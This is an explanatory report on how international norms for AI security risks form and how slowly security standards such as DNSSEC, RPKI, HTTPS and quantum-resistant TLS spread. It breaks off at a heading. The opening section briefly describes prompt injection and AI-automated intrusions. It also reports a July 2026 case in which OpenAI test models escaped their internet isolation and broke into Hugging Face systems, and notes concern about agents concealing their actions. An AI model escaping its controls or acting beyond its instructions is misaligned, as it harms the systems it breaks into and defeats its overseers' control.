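# International norms for AI security risks and the pace at which they take hold

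## What AI security risks are and how international norms are made

AI security risk is the risk of harm from attacks on AI systems, attacks people carry out with them, and break-ins by AI agents acting outside their instructions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools and networks. Governments, companies and engineers try to limit these harms through norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or engineers should behave, whether or not it is law. Some AI security norms are now in statutes, and many more are in declarations, company policies and technical documents.

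Norms take time to form, and usually more time to change behavior. Scholars have studied this process for decades, mostly in areas outside computing, such as land mines, air pollution and votes for women. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### Three kinds of risk

Attackers try to make an AI system misbehave or to take something from it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in an innocent-looking message to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model may follow the command because it cannot reliably tell its developer's instructions from the text that a user supplies. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned security teams about the technique. One of the centre's technical directors called it a mistake to treat prompt injection as a new version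 of SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Attackers can also corrupt the information a system relies on, or alter its components before anyone deploys it. If they steal a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, they can run the model themselves, and its developer cannot get the copy back.

Attackers use AI against ordinary targets such as companies, hospitals and government networks. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at the main decision points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, cites that case. In its assessment, AI had by then mostly made known methods of attack faster or larger in scale, and had not yet produced new kinds.

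They also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself in the real world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of unauthorized access by agents that occurred five months later, in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

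In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency divided AI risks in a similar way, into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*. The agency's "failures" category is wider than unauthorized access because it includes any tool that works badly. The narrower category of unauthorized access is more useful for tracking norms, because a different party then has to act on each kind of risk. Whoever builds or runs an AI system can defend it against attack. Criminals and states choose whether to attack others with AI. When an agent breaks into a system without being told to, there may be no attacker, and the duty to act falls on the developer or operator who gave the agent its tools and network access.

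### The instruments, from engineering practice to treaty

An engineering practice is a way of working that engineers or a company adopt for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both verify users' identities before giving them access to their models' advanced cyber abilities. Each company sets its own criteria for trust and for suspending access, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* pointed out. A company that abandons such a practice may lose customers or reputation, but it breaks no law unless some other rule requires the practice. Design can still constrain people more tightly than a statute. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture is a form of regulation. Software that refuses an action stops the user whether or not a legislature has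 considered the matter.

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, configure or test something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national delegations have equal votes. The IEEE, an engineers' association, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that such standards are mostly voluntary until policymakers refer to them in regulation, when they can become binding. The ISO and IEC process is slow, and committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may reopen one sooner. Most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall. A firm that ignores a voluntary standard may lose a certificate or contract,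 but penalties require a government to decide who must comply and who inspects.

Soft law means written commitments, such as declarations and codes, that are not legally binding. Governments and international organizations write most of it, sometimes with companies. The UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace are soft law, and so is the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. All 193 of UNESCO's members at the time adopted the recommendation; the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 without adopting it. A government that ignores soft law faces criticism and some loss of standing. Soft law is attractive because it can be agreed quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that non-binding agreements would come first in AI because treaty-making is painstaking and, on many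 AI questions, would be impossible in the short and medium term.

Courts and regulators enforce national law. Legislatures pass it, agencies add detailed rules, and offenders can be fined, as under the European Union's AI Act. (EU regulations apply within member states much as national law does.) *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, notes that governments can also uphold many safety requirements just by making sure that existing product liability law applies.

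A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it after their governments have negotiated and signed it. No world police force enforces treaties, but when a member breaks one, the others can protest, impose sanctions or, if the text provides for it, go to a tribunal. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents thought robust global treaties or governing bodies for AI by the end of the decade were highly desirable, but considerably less likely than desirable.

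A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The best-known model is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and Singapore proposed a framework convention for AI safeguards in September 2026. Such a treaty is at the top of this ladder, which ranks instruments by legal form rather than effect, but its first version may require less of a company than a good national statute does. Biometric Update noted that the AI proposal leaves open whether one country would recognize another's safety evaluations and whether any international body would have its own enforcement powers.

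### How a norm spreads

*Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual account of how an expectation held by a few people becomes a rule for most governments. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization.

Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, who hold strong views about proper conduct and try to persuade governments to share them. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He later helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. He and his allies had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from and a way of naming the problem that others will adopt. For AI, *Architecture Without an Architect?* discusses an account in which small, informal groups of like-minded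 states and experts settle norms first and wider institutions adopt them later, though the resulting rules are more fragmented.

This stage can last a very long time. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to accept women's suffrage. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many without pressure from a domestic movement.

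What happened around 1930 was a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative rules for recognizing one. A norm rarely tips before about a third of the world's states have accepted it, and those adopters have to include some "critical" states, meaning states whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. The ban on anti-personnel land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997. France and Britain, both mine producers, came over in the middle of that year, and by December the count was 124. (The article describes those 124 as ratifications. December 1997 was the signing; ratification followed country by country.)

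After the tipping point, governments' reasons for joining change. They join to look legitimate at home and abroad, to conform, or because their leaders want to be well thought of. States that have already joined praise or censure the rest, and add material rewards and penalties. A written text helps by making clear what counts as a violation, but the suffrage norm cascaded without one. A norm is internalized when people stop arguing about it. At that stage, it takes hold largely through habit and professional training, as when doctors learn in training to put life first.

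Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point when they do, and they stress that many never reach one. They suggest a treaty's entry into force, the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, as a usable sign of critical mass. The sign's reliability depends on how many ratifications the negotiators happened to require.

For AI, the harder question is which countries count as critical. Carnegie Endowment observed that advanced AI development and chips are concentrated in a handful of countries. Margarita Petrova, who studied the mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, found that both norms cascaded quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm take off. Her findings probably carry over to norms about defending one's own systems, which any country can adopt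 alone with some benefit. They probably apply much less well to norms about how developers test and release models. A country that gives up its mines reduces the number in use whatever the United States does, but a country with no frontier developer (one that builds some of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has no such developer to regulate.

### Five dates

Recording the same five dates for each norm is enough to compare how quickly norms take hold: when people knew of the problem, when negotiators agreed on a text, when the text came into force, when those bound by it carried out their duties, and when someone measured an effect. The gaps between these dates are the delays. The mine ban illustrates them.

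| Date | Mine ban | Gap since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Problem known | October 1992: six organizations launch a campaign for a ban | n/a |
| Text agreed | September 1997 | about 5 years |
| Text in force | March 1999 | 18 months |
| Duties carried out | March 2003: deadline for the first members to destroy their stockpiles | 4 years |
| Effect measured | 2013: recorded casualties at less than half the 1999 level | about 10 years |

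This treaty took roughly two decades to go from campaign to measured effect, and campaigners consider it one of the quick ones. The table simplifies the history. Governments had already restricted mines in a 1980 protocol, and counting from then makes the first gap seventeen years instead of five. The fourth date is a range, because members had ten years to clear mined ground and many asked for longer. The last date is the least reliable, because casualty figures also change when wars start or end.

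The word "adoption" is misleading in the middle of the sequence because formally accepting a text is separate from changing conduct. For this reason, Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm's existence from behaviour. Their evidence for a norm is that people feel obliged to explain themselves, as when the United States kept its mines in Korea but gave reasons for keeping them. The gap between text and conduct is sometimes deliberate, as in the original AI Act, where most provisions were to apply only two years after entry into force. More often it reflects missing capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements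 for reporting AI incidents.

### Why rules come late

In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to move faster than governance and regulation. Slow institutions contribute to the problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant described how gridlocked legislation and very slow court proceedings leave some problems under rules written for an older technology and others without meaningful oversight.

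AI can change faster than international standards are revised. A statement about autonomous attacks that was correct in February 2026 was out of date by July, while an ISO committee typically reviews a standard after five years. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities.

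One expert in the European survey objected that regulation does not always lag, because laws like the AI Act are technology-neutral and set out values to which new products must conform. This seems right for broad duties, such as an obligation to test a system before release, which still applies when a new model appears. Technology-neutral wording helps less with specifying the test, which has to name particular attacks and defences and so becomes outdated as fast as the technology changes.

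A faster legislature would still face the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read his remedies. Collingridge wanted people to be able to correct their decisions later, so he advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

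Societies have since managed technological risks better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and examines where societies have coped. They did well against pollution, where the technology might be new but the harmful substances were familiar. They also did well in civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power. The risks there were hard to calculate but were confined to a limited number of facilities or standardized machines, run by competent organizations that could build in layers of protection. Societies have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities.

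AI security falls on both sides of that line. Much of the knowledge is old. The UN panel's first lesson from the July break-in was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and most AI-assisted attacks in the Safety Report's evidence used familiar methods. Prompt injection is less familiar, and agents that conceal what they are doing, which the panel considered the graver concern, are less familiar still. Control is easier while a few developers hold the strongest models on their own computers, as it was with reactors, but becomes much harder once the weights leave those computers.

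## 1969 to 2014: security added late to the internet

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Department of Defense began running in late 1969 so that researchers at distant sites could share computers. An informal group of graduate students wrote its first protocol, or set of rules, for exchanging data between computers. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) draws on this history for lessons about the newer protocols that connect AI agents to other systems. According to the paper, the early designers had little reason to plan for attackers, because the users were a small, closed and mostly academic community and access from home seemed implausible. Strong security also seemed undesirable, because measures strict enough to protect privacy would block the flow of information, and probably futile, because the users had the skill to get around them.

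The first protocol could not handle radio and satellite networks, so engineers replaced it with TCP/IP, which still carries internet traffic. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET's managers permanently disabled the old protocol, and every machine had to switch to the new one. By the time security became urgent, nobody had the authority to require every machine to upgrade.

### The Morris worm and Bellovin's flaws

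In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it disabled more than 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those then connected. The worm made it hard to argue that trust between colleagues could protect a growing network, but it relied on mistakes in particular programs, which programmers could correct.

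By then Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had nearly finished a paper on weaknesses in the internet's protocols themselves, which better programming would not remove. *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* came out in April 1989. About fifteen years later he reprinted it with comments as *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*. He wrote there that bugs come and go, but protocol flaws are very hard to fix, especially if the repaired machines must still work with all the others.

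One attack exploited trust in addresses. Many computers running Berkeley's version of Unix accepted commands from a machine because of the address on its messages, and anyone could write a false address. To open a connection, the caller sends a number, the server replies with a number of its own, and the caller has to repeat the server's number. An impostor never sees the reply, because it goes to the machine whose address was faked, but Morris had already discovered that the impostor could guess the server's number. Berkeley systems raised the number by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for every new connection. An attacker could open an ordinary connection, note the current number, work out the next one and send commands while posing as the trusted machine.

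Following the official specification exactly would not have helped much. It called for a counter that increased about 250,000 times a second. Bellovin calculated that an attacker who could time the round trip to within 10 milliseconds would have about 2,500 possible numbers to try. At five seconds a guess, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of succeeding in about two hours and would be almost certain to succeed within a day.

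His other main worry was routing, the process of choosing the path traffic takes across networks. Routing protocols had little or no authentication, so a machine could announce a false route and others would use it. Bellovin had seen this happen by accident at Bell Labs, when someone plugged a new workstation into the wrong network and it took over the gateway's address. He reasoned that if it could happen by accident, someone could do it on purpose.

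These warnings had little effect for years. Hardly anyone else paid attention to number guessing until Kevin Mitnick used it to attack Tsutomu Shimomura's computers, a few years after the paper. Bellovin eventually devised a cryptographic fix, but later regretted that it had not spread more widely. Routing attacks took even longer to appear, and for a long time they were, by his account, the only attacks in the paper that nobody had seen in real use. He also conceded to critics that trusting addresses was a practice in Berkeley's software that no standards body had ever approved.

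### What DNSSEC and RPKI protect

Engineers designed separate fixes for the internet's naming and routing systems. The domain name system (DNS) works as a directory, turning a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Its original design has no way to prove that an answer is genuine. An attacker on the network path, such as someone running a rogue wireless access point, can return a false address and send the user to a fake site.

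DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds digital signatures to DNS answers. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes the signatures as a chain of trust. The user's software starts with one public key, for the root at the top of the directory. The root's key signs the key of .com, which signs the key of example.com, which signs the address itself. If an answer is changed along the way, its signature fails the check. DNSSEC does not hide the answers or stop an attacker from blocking them.

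DNSSEC, the system for signing domain names, works only if two groups act. The owner of a name must sign it and have the level above it in the naming hierarchy publish a link to the key, a step called secure delegation. The operators of resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, must set them to check the signatures, which is called validation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols, first specified DNSSEC in 1997 and published a revised version in 2005. This is why Bucknall and colleagues date DNSSEC to 2005, while others say it is nearly thirty years old. The DNS root zone had no signature until 2010.

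Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects internet routes. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and for decades they mostly took these announcements on trust. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* recounts how, on 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on, and for roughly two hours YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of the networks allowed to announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record. This check covers only where a route starts, not the path it takes.

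### How far they have spread

In a September 2024 talk, *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?*, Geoff Huston of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, asked why DNSSEC had taken almost 30 years to reach about 10% of domain names and a third of users. The 10% came from a list of a million popular names. For 2025, APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives 7% for secure delegation and 36% for validation. Jantzen and Thomassen's *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (2025) gives a somewhat higher figure, 18%, for the thousand most popular domains.

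DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and the signature is validated, and often these conditions are not both met. About 99% of measured users in Ghana can validate signatures, but the country's own .gh domain is unsigned, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*. The latest figures, from TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), cover one large public resolver, Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, in September 2026. In that month, 10.36% of its queries were for signed domains and only 0.54% were validated from end to end.

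RPKI started later and has gone much further. Among routes for IPv4, the older form of internet address, the share with a valid record rose from 14.39% in 2019 to 51.14% in 2025, according to a study for LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. Counts differ by source. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) uses a US government monitor to date the first majority to 1 May 2024, but Huston's talk four months later put the share of routes without a record at 54%. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share with a valid record at 60.3% in February 2026, and in IPinfo's data it had reached 68% by 28 September.

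The five dates used above for the mine ban also fit these standards, except that standards are not binding and so have no entry into force. The closest equivalent is the date a standard was ready for general use.

| | DNSSEC | RPKI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem known | By the mid-1990s | 1989, in Bellovin's paper |
| Text agreed | 1997, revised in 2005 | Work began in 2006 |
| Ready for general use | 2010: signed root | 2011: first certificates |
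| Carried out | 2025: 7% of names | May 2024: over half of IPv4 routes |
| Effect measured | September 2026: end-to-end validation for 0.54% of queries to one resolver | 2026: routes that fail the check hardly spread |

RPKI, the better of the two, took 13 years to get from its first certificates to covering half of all routes, a point it reached 35 years after Bellovin's warning. The last row for RPKI is the most encouraging. IPinfo, which monitors routes from several hundred points around the internet, sees a typical route with a valid record from 596 of them and a typical route that fails the check from two.

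### Practical obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles to adding security late from economic ones. An owner who wants to upgrade faces a practical obstacle if the upgrade costs money, slows machines, breaks things or does not fit older equipment.

The extra data DNSSEC required was an early difficulty. A study cited by Ozment and Schechter estimated that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth needed to serve a registry's directory. VeriSign, which runs .com, kept records for 40 million names in memory, and DNSSEC would probably have required more memory than its servers had.

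Breakage has been a longer-lasting problem. If an owner changes keys and the level above still points to the old one, validating resolvers treat the true answer as a forgery, and their users can lose access to the site until stored copies of the bad record expire. The root's operators planned to replace its key for the first time in October 2017, but waited a year because some resolvers did not seem to have the new one, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). RPKI has similar accidents. A misconfigured record knocked North Korea's tiny internet offline, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Lost records are harder to notice. When one operator lost four of its six records on 1 January 2026, no traffic stopped, but coverage in Mauritius fell from 94% to 69% of addresses over the year.

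Both systems tolerate older equipment. Resolvers still accept unsigned names, and networks still carry routes without a record. IPinfo found that a typical route without a record is visible from 595 points, one fewer than a typical protected route. This tolerance made gradual adoption possible, but it also means that an owner who does nothing loses no traffic.

### The bootstrapping problem

Even an upgrade that works perfectly faces economic obstacles, because the people who pay for it are often not the people who gain. In Ozment and Schechter's 2006 model of this problem, each user compares a fixed cost with a benefit that grows as others adopt, and adopts only when the benefit is larger. If the first adopters would lose money, nobody starts, even though many or all users would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this a bootstrapping problem.

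The idea can be put in one line. Let *x* be the share of networks that have adopted, *p* the benefit a network gets on its own, *v* the extra benefit it would get if everyone adopted, and *c* the cost. A network adopts if

p + v·x ≥ c

and adoption therefore sustains itself only once *x* reaches the critical share, (c − p)/v.

Suppose p = 2, v = 10 and c = 5. The first network to adopt gets a benefit of 2 at a cost of 5. When a tenth of networks have adopted, the benefit is 3, which is still less than the cost. At 30% the benefit reaches 5, and the rest then adopt without any pressure. Universal adoption would give every network a benefit of 12 for the same cost, but if no network has adopted, none gains by going first.

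| Intervention | What changes | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | p = 2, v = 10, c = 5 | 30% |
| Small subsidy | c falls to 4 | 20% |
| Large subsidy | c falls to 2 | None |
| Fine of 3 for every network that does not adopt | Adopting gains 3 in value, as if p were 5 | None |
| Bundle with a product useful to a lone adopter | p rises to 4 | 10% |
| Bundle with a product useful only once others have it | v rises to 15 | 20% |

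Subsidies and fines can remove the threshold. Raising *v* only lowers it, because *v* measures a benefit that a network gets only when others adopt too. A mandate that covers only some networks leaves the threshold at 30% but raises *x*, the share that have adopted, toward it. If a government can compel 30% of networks, the others follow, but if it can compel only 20%, those networks pay 5 for a benefit of 4 and the others stay out.

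All three kinds of intervention were under way or under discussion for DNSSEC in 2006. The US Department of Homeland Security was funding free software, which lowers *c*. Federal officials were considering requiring DNSSEC at government agencies with certain security needs. Engineers had proposed bundling DNSSEC with a directory record that marks a site as always using a secure connection, because such a record is of little value unless a signature protects it.

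Secure Shell (SSH), a tool for controlling a remote computer, needed no such help. An organization could install it on its own machines and get nearly the full benefit at once, so *p* exceeded *c* from the start.

Systems that prove a sender's identity face another obstacle to adoption. Ozment and Schechter give the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to be from Alice. If Bob accepts it, signatures give him no protection, but if he refuses all unsigned mail, he loses touch with everyone who has not adopted them. In the simplified model, this reduces the benefit of adopting by, say, 10·(1 − x), which shrinks as adoption grows, and the critical share rises from 30% to 65%. DNSSEC avoids this problem because each level of the directory records whether the level below has signatures, so a resolver can detect when a missing signature is suspicious.

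The formula uses a straight line, so each adopter adds the same value. Ozment and Schechter used a logarithmic curve, in which the first adopters add much more value than the last. With their formula and the same maximum of 10, the critical share drops from 30% to under 0.1%. DNSSEC passed that level long ago and has not taken off, so these invented numbers should not be read as estimates. The critical share depends heavily on how much value the first few adopters add for the next one, which is very hard to measure.

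DNSSEC also depends on two groups, those who sign domain names and those who run the resolvers that check the signatures. Each group benefits more when more of the other takes part, which Ozment and Schechter compared to the relationship between owners of video recorders and shops that rent tapes. They expected a combination of mandates, bundling and subsidies to be enough for widespread adoption among those who would benefit, but did not say how fast it would come. Twenty years later, adoption is at 7%, which is hard to call widespread.

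Their model treats every user as an independent decision-maker, but some of the fastest progress has come where users did not decide independently. China's national registry began publishing RPKI records for the country's main carriers in April 2026. By July, Kentik reported, coverage had risen from 4% to 81%, and one record alone held nearly 20,000 authorizations. In the model's terms, a single coordinated decision moved a whole group past its threshold. CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* describes a study of 257 million domains that found a similar pattern. Signed names are concentrated at hosting companies that sign by default, so most owners of those names did not have to decide anything.

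### Is it a market failure?

Huston started from the same incentives but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Nothing forces a network to sign its names or publish its routes, and customers will not pay extra if it does, so owners put off the expense. Because adoption stays partial, programmers cannot rely on signed names or checked routes. They build protection into applications instead, mainly with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and confirms the server's identity. Huston argued that partly deployed DNSSEC or RPKI adds nothing once an application has TLS, so each application that adds TLS reduces the benefit of fixing the layer underneath.

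He first called this a market failure, then qualified the term. Money and value have moved from shared networks to content and services, which companies now place close to their users. He thinks the shared networks were left unsecured because of that shift, and that regulators would do more harm than good by forcing network operators to pay for securing them.

The DNSSEC figures since 2024 give little reason to disagree with him, but he now looks too pessimistic about routing. He said RPKI records were achieving very little, but by 2026 most of the important networks were dropping routes that failed the check. TLS also depends on the layers below it. On 28 August 2026 an attacker announced a forged route for 256 addresses belonging to Hetzner, a hosting company, and used it to obtain a genuine TLS certificate and deliver a malicious software update. Application security did not stop the attack,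 and neither did RPKI, because Hetzner's record was loose enough to permit the forged route. IPinfo found that 16.2% of IPv4 routes covered by RPKI had the same weakness.

Some of the blame may belong to DNSSEC's designers. *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) replies to an earlier essay by Huston. Edward Lewis, who was on the team that designed and prototyped DNSSEC, accepts that the economics are unfavorable but points out that free software and financial incentives from registries have not overcome the problem.

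He traces much of the trouble to assumptions of the 1990s. The designers did not trust computers connected to the network to hold private keys, so they required owners to prepare every signed answer in advance. This is simple for a name that exists, but to prove that a name does not exist, DNSSEC has to reveal which names come before and after the gap. That makes answers longer and discloses more than the question needs. The designers also wanted to minimize contact between levels of the directory, so they introduced two kinds of key where one can do, which doubled the work of managing them. They expected adoption to start with individual owners and reach the root last, but the reverse happened. By some estimates, more than 90% of the root and other top-level zones are signed, compared with under 10% of the names below. The experts who tested early versions could write programs to get around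 difficulties that an ordinary operator cannot overcome.

Lewis's account and the economic one are partly compatible, since a clumsy design is one reason *c* is high, but they differ on the remedy. If incentives are the whole problem, a subsidy or mandate should work on the protocol as it stands. Lewis thinks many operators understand DNSSEC well and have good reasons to refuse it, and that someone should collect those reasons and use them in a redesign.

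The evidence favors a middle position. Jantzen and Thomassen found places where 50 to 70% of names have secure delegation under the same protocol, so its design does not prevent wide adoption. But several of the national registries with high rates have automated the exchange of keys between levels, which removes much of the manual work that Lewis complains about. Registries for .com and other generic domains need approval to do this from ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, and were still waiting for it as of February 2026. The .com domain alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world's total.

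## 2014 to 2026: why some security upgrades spread quickly

Web encryption was also a late addition to the internet. It spread slowly for about fifteen years, then became normal between 2015 and 2020. HTTPS encrypts web pages by running HTTP, the protocol that carries them, inside TLS. Without TLS, anyone on the path between a reader and a website can read or change the pages.

### How HTTPS became normal

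The IETF published TLS in 1999 and HTTPS in 2000. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sites at first used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry's rules required it. A site owner needed a certificate, a file signed by an organization that browsers trust, to confirm that a key belonged to a particular domain. Certificates cost money and were hard even for specialists to install, and owners lost very little by not using HTTPS.

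That changed within a few years. In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer, opened to the public. It issued certificates for free and automated most of the work. A program on the owner's server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, and the program posts that value on the site. Let's Encrypt then checks that the value is there, which shows that the applicant controls the domain, and issues the certificate. The program repeats the exchange before the certificate expires. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Google's Chrome browser began labeling sites without HTTPS "Not Secure" in 2018 and began trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021, as Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) recounts.

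*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome loaded 30 to 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95 to 99% by about 2020, depending on the operating system. The share of websites using HTTPS lagged behind the share of page loads, because people spend most of their time on a few large sites. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default, and most small sites did not support HTTPS at all.

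These totals cannot show how much each change contributed. The 2018 label cannot have started the climb, which began about three years earlier, and federal websites are too small a part of the web to explain it. Free certificates probably mattered most for small sites, because they removed the price and most of the labor. HTTPS also had an advantage over DNSSEC because browsers already supported it, so a site that adopted it protected its visitors at once, without waiting for enough others to do the same.

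HTTPS has spread slowly since 2020. The largest remaining source of plain HTTP is sites at private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal site. Many networks use the same private address for different machines, so there is no single owner for a certificate to identify. Excluding private sites raises HTTPS's share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

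Google planned for Chrome 154, in October 2026, to ask users' permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. A similar warning in 2015 would have interrupted people constantly. Even a company that controls a default setting often has to wait until most websites have adopted a change before it can enforce it.

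### Three versions of TLS

Recent upgrades to TLS have spread much faster than older ones. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three upgrades.

| Upgrade | Time since standard | Share of websites |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | Nearly 5 years | 15% |
| TLS 1.3 | 2 years 4 months | About 48% |
| Quantum-resistant key exchange | 1 year 3 months | 47% |

Individual operators mostly moved to TLS 1.2 one at a time. A few large companies turned on TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, for all the sites they served. Many of these companies run content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site on servers around the world and handle visitors' connections on the owner's behalf.

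The third upgrade protects against large quantum computers, which do not yet exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a computer could break the public-key methods that TLS relies on. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one is built. The most urgent task is therefore to secure key exchange, the opening step in which browser and server agree on a secret key. Protecting server signatures is less urgent, because an attacker would need a quantum computer at the moment of connection to forge one.

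The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Websites use ML-KEM in a hybrid with an older method, X25519. The two sides of a connection derive their key from both methods, so an attacker has to break both.

The 47% in the table slightly overstates adoption of the new method because it covers only the 684,494 domains that completed a TLS 1.3 connection in every round of the study. As a share of the full million domains, it is about 32%, or roughly 40% after removing those that failed before any encryption was negotiated. The starting date also makes adoption look faster. By then, NIST had spent eight years evaluating candidates and Google had tried an early version in Chrome in 2016, so much of the engineering was already done.

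### Two billion connections

Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured this upgrade by making more than two billion TLS connections to a million leading domains. They connected from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. Their software first offered every method it supported and recorded which one the server chose. It then offered only the older methods, and finally tested the newer ones one at a time to see what else the server would accept.

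In July 2025, 31.26% of the domains that connected in every round chose a quantum-resistant method, rising to 47.37% in November and 49.22% in March 2026. Growth slowed from sixteen percentage points in the first four months to less than two in the next four, which suggests that most of the easy gains had already been made. No domain that adopted the method later dropped it, and none used quantum-resistant signatures.

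Most owners of domains that used the new encryption method had probably made no decision about it. Companies that manage encryption for their customers accounted for 93.92% of these domains, and two of them, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70%. More than 75% of domains whose TLS settings such companies appeared to manage used the method. Fewer than 10% of domains whose owners appeared to manage their own settings did, although OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had included the new methods since April 2025.

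Performance was a minor obstacle. The new method added about 1,100 bytes in each direction, but the median difference in connection time was zero, though Google had earlier measured a 4% median slowdown in Chrome on desktop computers.

Many sites that adopted the modern key exchange still accepted obsolete encryption. Among provider-managed domains, 73.6% of those with the new key exchange accepted at least one obsolete encryption option, compared with 49.9% of similar domains without it. Large providers keep old options so that old devices can connect. Owners who had upgraded their own sites were slightly stricter than those who had not.

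HTTPS and the new key exchange compare as follows on the five dates used for earlier norms.

| | HTTPS | Quantum-resistant key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Problem known | Mid-1990s | 1994: Shor's algorithm |
| Text agreed | 2000 | August 2024 |
| Ready for general use | December 2015: free, automated certificates | April 2025: included in OpenSSL |
| Carried out | About 2020: 95 to 99% of Chrome page loads | November 2025: 47% of domains with TLS 1.3 |
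| Effect measured | No direct measure, since prevented eavesdropping leaves no trace | Impossible before a large quantum computer exists |

### National deadlines

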